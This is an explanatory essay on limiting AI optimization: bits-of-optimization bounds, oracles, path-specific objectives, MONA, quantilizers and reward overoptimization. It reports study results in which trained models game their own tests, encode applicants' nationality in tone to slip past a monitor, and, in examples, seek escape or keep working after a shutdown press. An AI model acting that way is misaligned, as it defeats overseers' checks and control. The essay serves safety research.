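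The case for narrow outputs rests on a theorem that John Wentworth proved about bits of optimization. It compares two versions of the world. In one the optimizer produces an output, in the other a reference process does, and everything else works in the same way. Call the output M₀, the things it affects directly M₁, the things those affect M₂, and so on. At each stage, Wentworth measures optimization as the KL divergence of the optimized distribution from the reference distribution, written here as D(M₀), D(M₁) and so on. If the optimizer always produces the same outcome, this is minus the logarithm of that outcome's reference probability. The theorem is

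D(M₁) ≤ D(M₀)

and likewise for every later stage. The proof calculates the divergence of M₀ and M₁ together in two ways.

1. Working forwards, the joint divergence is D(M₀) plus the average divergence of M₁ once M₀ is known. The world responds to any given output in the same way in both versions, so the second term is zero and the joint divergence is D(M₀).
2. Working backwards, the joint divergence is D(M₁) plus the average divergence of M₀ once M₁ is known. No KL divergence is negative, so the joint divergence is at least D(M₁).
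3. Therefore D(M₀) ≥ D(M₁).

Suppose a panel has 16 buttons. Each button lights one of eight lamps, and each lamp has two buttons. The reference process presses a random button, and the optimizer always presses the same one. The divergence is 4 bits at the buttons and 3 bits at the lamps. The 1-bit difference is the second term in step 2. It arises because, when we know which lamp is lit, the reference process is equally likely to have pressed either of that lamp's two buttons.

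Information theorists call this kind of result a data processing inequality, and knew it long before Wentworth applied it to optimization. It is also a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform over N states at every stage, the divergence equals log₂ N minus the entropy, so entropy rises as the divergence shrinks.

### An hour at the keyboard

One commenter illustrates the theorem with a player who wants every character in an online game to drop dead at once. If the game accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second and the player has an hour, the player can send 36 million bits. If the reference player presses keys at random, every sequence of inputs has a reference probability of 2^−36,000,000, so neither the player's output nor anything it causes can diverge from the reference by more than 36 million bits. The player can guarantee the mass death only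 if random key presses would cause it with a probability of at least 2^−36,000,000.

Another commenter objects that this hardly needs a theorem, because a random presser has some chance of playing any given sequence, including the best one. By the same reasoning, n bits of output can make any outcome at most 2ⁿ times as likely as random output would. This limit, like the one for n bits of observation, is useful only when n is small.

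The guarantee also depends on the random reference. When nobody is playing, a real game receives no key presses. A player who presses even one key has infinite divergence from that constant output, so the theorem allows any amount of optimization. For a trained neural network, Wentworth suggests using the outputs of a randomly initialized network as the reference. For the game, one could use a statistical model of how people usually play. If the model gives a key a 1% chance of being pressed at some moment, pressing it adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to the player's total, and leaving it alone adds about 0.014 bits. The total is finite if the model gives every input a nonzero probability, but its size depends on the model.

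### Short messages with large effects

A short message can have a large effect, like the password that unlocks a million bits. If a 50-bit command wipes a disk of a million random bits, the divergence at the disk is only 50 bits, because random typing would wipe it one time in 2⁵⁰. The theorem limits how improbable a result can be under the reference, but not how much of the world changes.

A commenter points out that a few lines of code sent to a remote server might start a superintelligence that optimizes the entire world. If the code is 400 bits long, the whole result counts as at most 400 bits of optimization by the sender. The sender gets no further credit because the superintelligence would do the same things if random typing started it. Wentworth replies that the sender has not chosen what the superintelligence aims for. Selecting one of 1,024 goals would take another 10 bits. This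 is correct, but it does little to protect people if most of those goals are bad for them. A narrow channel prevents a system from selecting precisely among outcomes, but it prevents a disaster only if no permitted message can cause one.

### Counting observation and output together

The ring seems to contradict the theorem. The marble starts in a random slot, so the sighted controller uses all 16 shifts equally often. If the reference controller chooses shifts at random, the divergence between their shifts is 0 bits. But the sighted controller always moves the marble to slot 0, so the divergence for the marble's final position is 4 bits.

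The final slot depends on both the start X and the shift A, so the first stage must include both. If the shift alone is treated as the first stage, step 1 of the proof fails, because a shift of 5 can leave the marble anywhere under the reference but always brings it to slot 0 under the sighted controller. Under the reference, all 256 combinations of start and shift are equally likely. The sighted controller uses only 16 of them, so the joint divergence is log₂(256/16) = 4 bits.

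In general, if the reference output ignores X, the joint divergence splits into two parts, and the result Y obeys

D(Y) ≤ D(A) + I(X;A)

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem also uses I(X;A), but adds it to the largest entropy reduction a blind policy can achieve. The table includes the controller that sees which quarter of the ring holds the marble and moves the marble to slots 0–3.

| Controller | Output, D(A) | Observation, I(X;A) | Limit | Result, D(Y) |
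|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees the quarter | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Sighted | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A monitor that recorded only how often each shift occurs could not distinguish the sighted controller from the random one. To limit the result, an engineer has to limit the sum of output and observation. Capping the number of possible outputs limits this sum when the reference gives them equal probability. With N outputs, the sum equals log₂ N − H(A|X), so it cannot exceed log₂ N however much the controller observes. With an uneven reference, the sum can exceed log₂ N, so it needs a separate limit.

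The sum also includes the 50 bits of a password learned in training, whether we treat the password as random or fixed. If it is fixed, the 50 bits count toward the output's divergence from random typing instead of toward I(X;A).

This kind of accounting misses any route that the model leaves out. If the controller can also tilt the ring, it can choose its shifts at random, score zero for both output and observation, and then roll the marble to slot 0 by tilting it. Timing can also be a hidden route. A yes-or-no answer that may arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments can carry 11 bits instead of 1.

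### Low-bandwidth oracles

An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that the oracle gets its highest reward for escaping. They also assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, so their analysis does not cover hidden routes of influence.

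A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no. To allow more general answers, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. An oracle that chooses among 32 answers, or five bits, can make an outcome at most 32 times as likely as a random choice from the list would. If no answer on the list can lead to an escape, the probability of escape is zero however the oracle chooses. The oracle's safety therefore depends on what the list contains, and a short list helps because people can examine each answer.

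The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together form a dangerous message. Several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, because both would gain from the escape.

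Even a safe list gives the oracle some influence. If the oracle names the stock that will rise most, investors may buy that stock and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. *Contest*, an announcement of prizes for good oracle questions, acknowledges that under these restrictions people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms.

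Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on the length of its answers. Occasionally, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event in question, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing from influencing them.

They tested this design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its predictions. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy could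 have predicted 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5.

### Objectives that ignore a causal path

The counterfactual oracle can affect its readers, but its reward does not depend on how they respond. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this kind of restriction to agents that act in the world. Consider a recommendation system that gets a reward for clicks:

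```
                  ┌──→ loyalty ──┐
articles shown ───┤              ├──→ clicks
                  └──→ tastes ───┘
```

The designers are happy for the system to earn loyalty through good service, but they don't want it to make users' tastes more predictable. They can't easily fix this with a better reward, because they would have to specify which tastes people should have. Farquhar and colleagues call such a part of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it and that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

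An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one of which acts only through the variable. If changing that copy can change the reward, the incentive exists. Carey, Langlois and colleagues proved in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a diagram with one decision permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. Both loyalty and tastes lie on such a chain.

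A path-specific objective gives an action this score:

the expected reward if the agent takes the action, but the delicate variable develops as it would have under a default action

For the recommendation system, this means predicting clicks from the loyalty its articles produce and the tastes users would have had anyway. The model used to compute the score no longer has an arrow from articles to tastes, so changing tastes cannot raise the score. The same method works on the ring if a controller gets its reward from a camera that reads the slot numbers, and the controller can also repaint those numbers. Scoring the result with the original numbers makes repainting useless, so the controller has to move the marble.

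A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example in which a system suggests five posts to each user. Users click on each post about cats with probability 0.5 and leave if they don't click. They click on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks becomes interested in pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If we predict clicks from the users' original interests, the panda posts would get only 0.66 clicks, so the system chooses cats.

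The default can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule for how the delicate variable usually develops, or from keeping the variable at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues require that the default not depend on the policy in training. The earlier *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalized an idea of Chris Olah's in which the default does depend on that policy, because it comes from the AI's own behaviour.

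In Taylor's example, an AI can make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press its shutdown button, or destroy the button and make 9. It can also shut down immediately, or press the button itself and then shut down. It gets utility from making paperclips if the button stays unpressed, and from shutting down if someone presses it. The AI evaluates each option as though it could not affect the chance of a press, so it gains nothing by destroying the button. But if it always made paperclips, people would always press the button, and shutting down would score higher. If it always shut down, nobody would press the button, and making paperclips would score higher. The only consistent policy is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half.

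In a ten-step version, people press the button after the eighth paperclip. One optimal policy makes 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half, so it sometimes keeps working after people have pressed the button. Removing the incentive to interfere with the button therefore does not ensure that the AI obeys it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a related method, which makes an agent prepare for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether people give it. They identify this method as a special case of a path-specific objective. Besides this indifference, their guarantee that shutdown benefits people requires an obedient, cautious agent and a vigilant human overseer.

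### Influence that remains as a side effect

A path-specific objective scores an agent using a causal model with an arrow removed, but the effect that arrow represents still exists in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person stays on the path takes the long way, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When this agent made random moves 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, averaging 1.43 points.

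They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal when they clicked and more interested in whatever they saw. All three kinds of default slowed the change in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. But tastes still changed, as they did even when a system recommended articles at random. An accurate system tends to show people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their tastes faster whether or not the system has an incentive to change them.

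Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability, and compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but doesn't break when used as a mallet. They concede that stability is hard to prove. A user who is most interested in radicalizing articles is not stable in this sense, because recommending articles that match the user's existing tastes would also radicalize the user.

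Armstrong and Gorman describe a more worrying case, where the protected variable is correlated with something the system is still allowed to influence. A mobile game's AI matches a new player with a skilled opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The player loses, overrates the sword and buys one. Suppose the designers score the AI on what the player would have bought if the match hadn't changed the player's opinion of the sword. The match also teaches the player about the game, and what the player learns can lead to purchases too. If the most profitable lessons come from the same matches that make players overrate the sword, the AI will still choose those matches.

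A researcher who helped develop control incentives agreed that the AI could still influence the variable as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish deliberate influence from side effects. A commenter warned in reply that the problem was worse, because the AI could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable deliberately.

Later work separates these kinds of influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention (why it chose its policy) from an instrumental control incentive (whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable). Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds "impact incentives", which cover influence on a variable either as a means to the reward or only as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also argues for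 a broader definition, because the older one allows a system's influence on people's preferences to be dismissed as accidental. The broader definitions are more useful for protecting the variable itself, since a change in a user's tastes affects the user equally whether or not the system had an incentive to cause it.

Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply outside a simulation. Scoring a recommendation requires predicting how users would behave if they had the loyalty that the recommendation produces but the tastes that the default would produce, a combination no user ever has. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot determine such effects without further assumptions. Designers also need to decide which variables count as delicate, find a way to observe them, and have a correct causal diagram. They can check for leftover influence with the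 interventions that measure causal information flow, but only on variables they have thought to protect.

### Approval instead of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes an agent's incentive to control its future states and rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take early steps that corrupt later evaluations. Under MONA, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent still has an incentive to control its current state and rewards, and long-term planning enters through the overseer's approval.

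They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

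In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application had little effect on the model's performance.

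The hidden signal shows that a summary can still carry forbidden information after one forbidden word is removed, so a channel that looks narrow needs care. The signal also returned under MONA when the researchers based approval on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval score. The model then learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. MONA works only if approval depends on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

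That leaves the overseer's judgement as an open channel, and the agent has an incentive to make bad actions look good. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. An agent trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players, would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The method removes only the incentives that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that has acquired a long-term goal from another part of its training could still pursue it over many steps.

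## Limiting how far outcomes may depart from a safe baseline

An alternative to restricting a system's channels is to limit how far its behaviour departs from a baseline that people already consider safe, such as the actions a human employee might take. The limit is set in bits. Unlike the penalties on gains in power, it needs no list of goals or abilities to watch. But the same number of bits can give very different protection, depending on how one measures the departure.

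### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design of this kind called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The baseline might be the actions of human traders, weighted by how often they take them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the traders. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only actions a trader might take.

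Let b(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and p(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops the actions below the cutoff and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they again add up to 1. (An action that straddles the cutoff keeps only part of its probability.) For every action, therefore,

p(a) ≤ b(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

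Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a)c(a)

A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the baseline's actions, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, or ten times for q = 0.1. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, only that ten times the baseline's expected harm would be acceptable. A breeder who keeps the best fraction q of a population selects in the same way, and the quantilizer's divergence from the baseline is likewise log₂(1/q), or 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

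On the ring, suppose the baseline is a random shift and the slots rank from 0 (best) to 15 (worst). A sighted controller with q = 1/4 picks at random among the four shifts that take the marble to slots 0–3, so it reaches slot 0 one time in four. If one of the 16 shifts would jam the machinery, the controller chooses that shift at most one time in four from any given start, whereas the baseline chooses it one time in 16.

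When the harm is unknown, no strategy offers a better trade-off between expected utility and worst-case expected harm than a quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proofs. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the baseline does, and all the harm lies in that action, expected harm rises t-fold. The limit on expected harm therefore depends on the largest such ratio. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under a cap on this ratio by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because it applies when people can specify a safe policy but know nothing about the harm except that it is never negative.

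The theorem doesn't cover hidden benefits. If people know only that the baseline does acceptably well overall, its unseen harms might be balanced by a few rare actions with enormous unseen benefits. A quantilizer might drop those actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey shows that if unseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned over and fell. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of human play, did better than the ordinary learner on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving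 a car up a hill and at pinball.

### The best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, a simple relative of the quantilizer, draws n actions from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers often use it with language models. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability is at most n times its baseline probability. The best of 16 samples therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/16.

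The KL divergence of best-of-n from the baseline is lower than log₂ n. Let u be an action's position in the baseline's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two samples tie, the winner is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to come from position u as a single sample would be. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio for the winner. Since the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, the divergence is

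ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. It is less than 4 bits because the best sample is not always near the top of the baseline. On average, the best of 16 samples ranks above 94% of the baseline, while a quantilizer with q = 1/16 ranks above 97%. The quantilizer thus achieves a higher average rank with the same worst-case guarantee, as Taylor's theorem implies.

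### Average and worst-case departures

Whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, the max-divergence takes its largest value:

D_max(p||b) = max over x of log₂(p(x)/b(x))

For the best of 16 samples, the max-divergence is 4 bits and the KL divergence is 2.65 bits. KL divergence is the average log probability ratio and max-divergence is the largest, so a cap on max-divergence also caps KL divergence, but a cap on KL divergence does not cap max-divergence.

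The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that a disaster has a baseline probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a max-divergence of 3.3 bits, so it can raise this probability to at most one in 100,000. Now suppose the system has a KL budget of 3.3 bits. If it causes the disaster 20% of the time and otherwise behaves like the baseline, its divergence is

0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.000001) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.999999) ≈ 3.5 − 0.3 ≈ 3.3 bits

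The KL budget therefore allows a risk 20,000 times as high. The disaster's ratio is enormous, but its logarithm is only 17.6 bits, and that logarithm has a weight of only one fifth in the average.

With a KL budget, making the disaster rarer under the baseline helps little. A budget of 3.3 bits guarantees that the disaster's probability stays below 1% only if its baseline probability is below about one in 10¹⁰². With a max-divergence budget of the same size, a baseline probability of one in 1,000 is low enough.

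A penalty for unusual actions has a similar weakness. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that subtracts such a penalty from each action's utility still tends to settle on one fixed action. If the baseline rarely takes that action, the agent is far more likely than the baseline to take it, and that action could carry all the hidden harm.

### True and proxy rewards in language models

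KL budgets are nevertheless common in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law predicts that optimizing a proxy too hard will worsen performance on the true objective, an effect researchers call overoptimization.

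Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on GPT-3 models. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimized for a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

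gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

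Some decline in the proxy's usefulness is unavoidable. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the reward and noise have equal variance, the true reward rises on average by only half as much as the proxy. It would still keep rising, though. Since the gold score fell, the proxy models' errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is inadequate for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. In their experiments a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since the gold score depended only on the divergence reached. Their curves don't show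 that the methods also differ in safety. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, but reinforcement learning with the same KL divergence has no such limit.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that adjust a language model directly from comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the results, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

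How large should the KL budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that with a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

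σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 ln N). Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the data can't support any further gain. The useful budget therefore grows very slowly with M. If every response is relevant, increasing M from 1,000 to a million only about doubles it.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, but log M explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the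 labels, the fit fell to around 95% or 96%.

Aouad and colleagues' theory is a useful guide to when more optimization stops helping, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward, so optimizing it harder never lowers the true reward on average. The theory therefore explains why gains level off, but not the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

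### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average proxy reward can then rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and the true reward does not change.

Suppose one response in 10¹² gets an undeserved reward of a million. If a language model learns to give such a response once in 10,000 times, its average proxy reward rises by 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.0025 bits, because the model behaves normally the rest of the time. Exploiting a more extreme error takes even less divergence. If one response in 10¹⁸ gets an undeserved reward of a billion, the model can achieve the same gain by giving it once in ten million times, with a KL divergence of less than four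 millionths of a bit.

A cap on max-divergence would stop this. In the first case, the response has become 100 million times as likely, a log ratio of 26.6 bits. With a cap of 3.3 bits, the model could give it at most once in 10¹¹ responses. Capping the reward itself would also help, because no error in the reward could then be large enough to justify such a rare response.

The result is less alarming when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty can then raise the true reward arbitrarily high, provided it has no upper limit. They examined two older open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about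 0.02. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true quality, and future reward models could have heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Limited capability and imperfect objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit optimization. It compares an agent that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes some objective. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective could rearrange the whole world.

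They then ask how much information about people's true values an objective must contain before a perfectly informed agent can safely maximize it. In their model, each outcome's true value is an independent random draw, unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. The required number of bits is at least

(1/attainability) × D(safe level || default level)

A capable agent has some average chance of bringing about each outcome if it tries, and attainability is the highest of these chances. The divergence compares two biased coins. One coin's chance of heads is the value that counts as safe, and the other's is roughly the value that results from maximizing an unrelated objective. If these values are 0.5 and 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits about people's values, which is the divergence divided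 by the attainability. Information about one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent probably can't reach that outcome and needs many alternatives.

Treating values as independent is a strong assumption, because it means that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes that have the same value, and argue that the requirement may remain just as large. But the groups' values are still independent. Real values have patterns that cut across many kinds of outcome, such as people's wish to stay alive, so the numbers may be far too pessimistic.

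Their other main result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from a baseline

where λ is the optimization pressure, and the baseline chooses at random among the best policies available to someone with no information. They proved that however few bits the objective contains, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better expected true value than the baseline. They assume that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value.

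This is because a very small increase in pressure changes the true value in proportion to its covariance with the proxy. So a proxy that is right slightly more often than wrong can help at first, even if maximizing it would be disastrous. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them. The improvement may also be tiny, and some outcomes can still be disastrous even if the average is better than the baseline's.

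The railway example from Cross and colleagues, in which the agent wrongly gives a train collision the top score, illustrates these limits. When all four switch settings start equally likely, the covariance is slightly negative, so even a little optimization under their exponential rule (a small k) hurts. An alternative baseline gives the collision a probability of 1% and each of the other settings 33%.

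| System | Expected human value | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.66 | 1% |
| Exponential rule, k = 9 | 0.82 | 6% |
| Exponential rule, k = 50 | 0.16 | 82% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

Under the exponential rule, human value peaks near k = 9, where the chance of a collision is six times the baseline's. An engineer who tuned k for the best average result would accept that risk. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 has almost the same KL divergence, about 1 bit, and does just as well on average with a third as many collisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer always causes a collision, because the 1% of outcomes the agent ranks highest are all collisions.

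Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, but their theorems concern what happens as k grows without limit. They proved that, in a world with continuous states, no test that tolerates some disagreement with human values can exclude every catastrophic value function, because an agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state. The theorems do not show how likely training is to produce such a function.

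Combining their test with a quantilizer gives a guarantee. Suppose the test establishes that the agent's values are seriously wrong in less than a fraction β of states drawn from the baseline. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of those states then selects a seriously misvalued one with probability less than β/q. With β at one in 10,000 and q = 0.1, the probability is below one in 1,000. This bound holds however much the agent overvalues such a state, whereas a maximizer would choose the state if the agent valued it above all others.

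### Setting the cap from data

A user normally knows what risk is acceptable but not what cap on the ratio to set. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cap from records of a policy already known to be safe. To estimate the new policy's risk, the method reweights each recorded action by how much more or less often the new policy would take it. It repeats this for progressively looser caps, starting with the strictest, and chooses the last one before the estimate plus a safety margin exceeds the user's limit. The system then proposes actions and randomly rejects some so that the final probabilities stay within the cap.

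The method guarantees a limit on expected loss without a model of which actions are dangerous. It assumes that losses have a known maximum and that the environment stays the same. Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical questions, on choosing which data to learn from, and on designing biological molecules. In the last task, moderate caps sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that nobody could make.

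Showing that a risk is very low takes a very long record, however. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses a standard calculation to bound a safe policy's violation rate from the number of runs it has completed without a violation. After 1,000 such runs, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs. If a new policy may be up to ten times as likely as the safe policy to commit a violation, these limits become about 3% and one in 100,000.

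### Unsafe baselines

A limit set relative to a baseline gives little protection against harms that are already common in the baseline. If human operators cause a serious accident once in 100 shifts, the guarantee for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still allows an accident on every shift. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the system uses. A model of human behaviour might give a bizarre action a probability of one in 1,000 when real people would take it once in a billion times. The system could then choose that action far more often than its designers expect.

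On the other hand, a good baseline protects against dangers that nobody listed. People often worry that an AI that aims for merely good results might build a maximizer to achieve them. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the task to a maximizer is very unusual under the baseline.

A baseline may also change once people start selecting from it. In the discussion of *When to use quantilization*, a commenter considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Choosing at random among teachers with good scores works if only a limited amount of the performance is fake. But if teachers know how the selection works, they may all start teaching to the test.

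### Small departures over many steps

A cap on each action can become worthless over a long task. Cloete and colleagues proved that if each action is at most α times as likely as under the safe policy, the probability of a violation during T steps is at most

(the safe policy's probability) × αᵀ

With α = 1.1, each action can depart from the safe policy by at most 0.14 bits. After 10 steps, a violation can be at most 2.6 times as likely as under the safe policy. After 100 steps the factor is nearly 14,000, so a one-in-a-million risk could become 1.4%. After 200 steps the upper limit on that risk exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the risk.

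This worst case can happen when a disaster requires several unusual actions in a row. If it requires three, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each one ten times as likely, the disaster becomes 1,000 times as likely. If each action instead causes its own separate harm, the total expected harm rises at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions by assuming that harms are separate in this way, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. The assumption does not hold for long plans whose steps look harmless individually, which are among the main concerns about capable AI systems.

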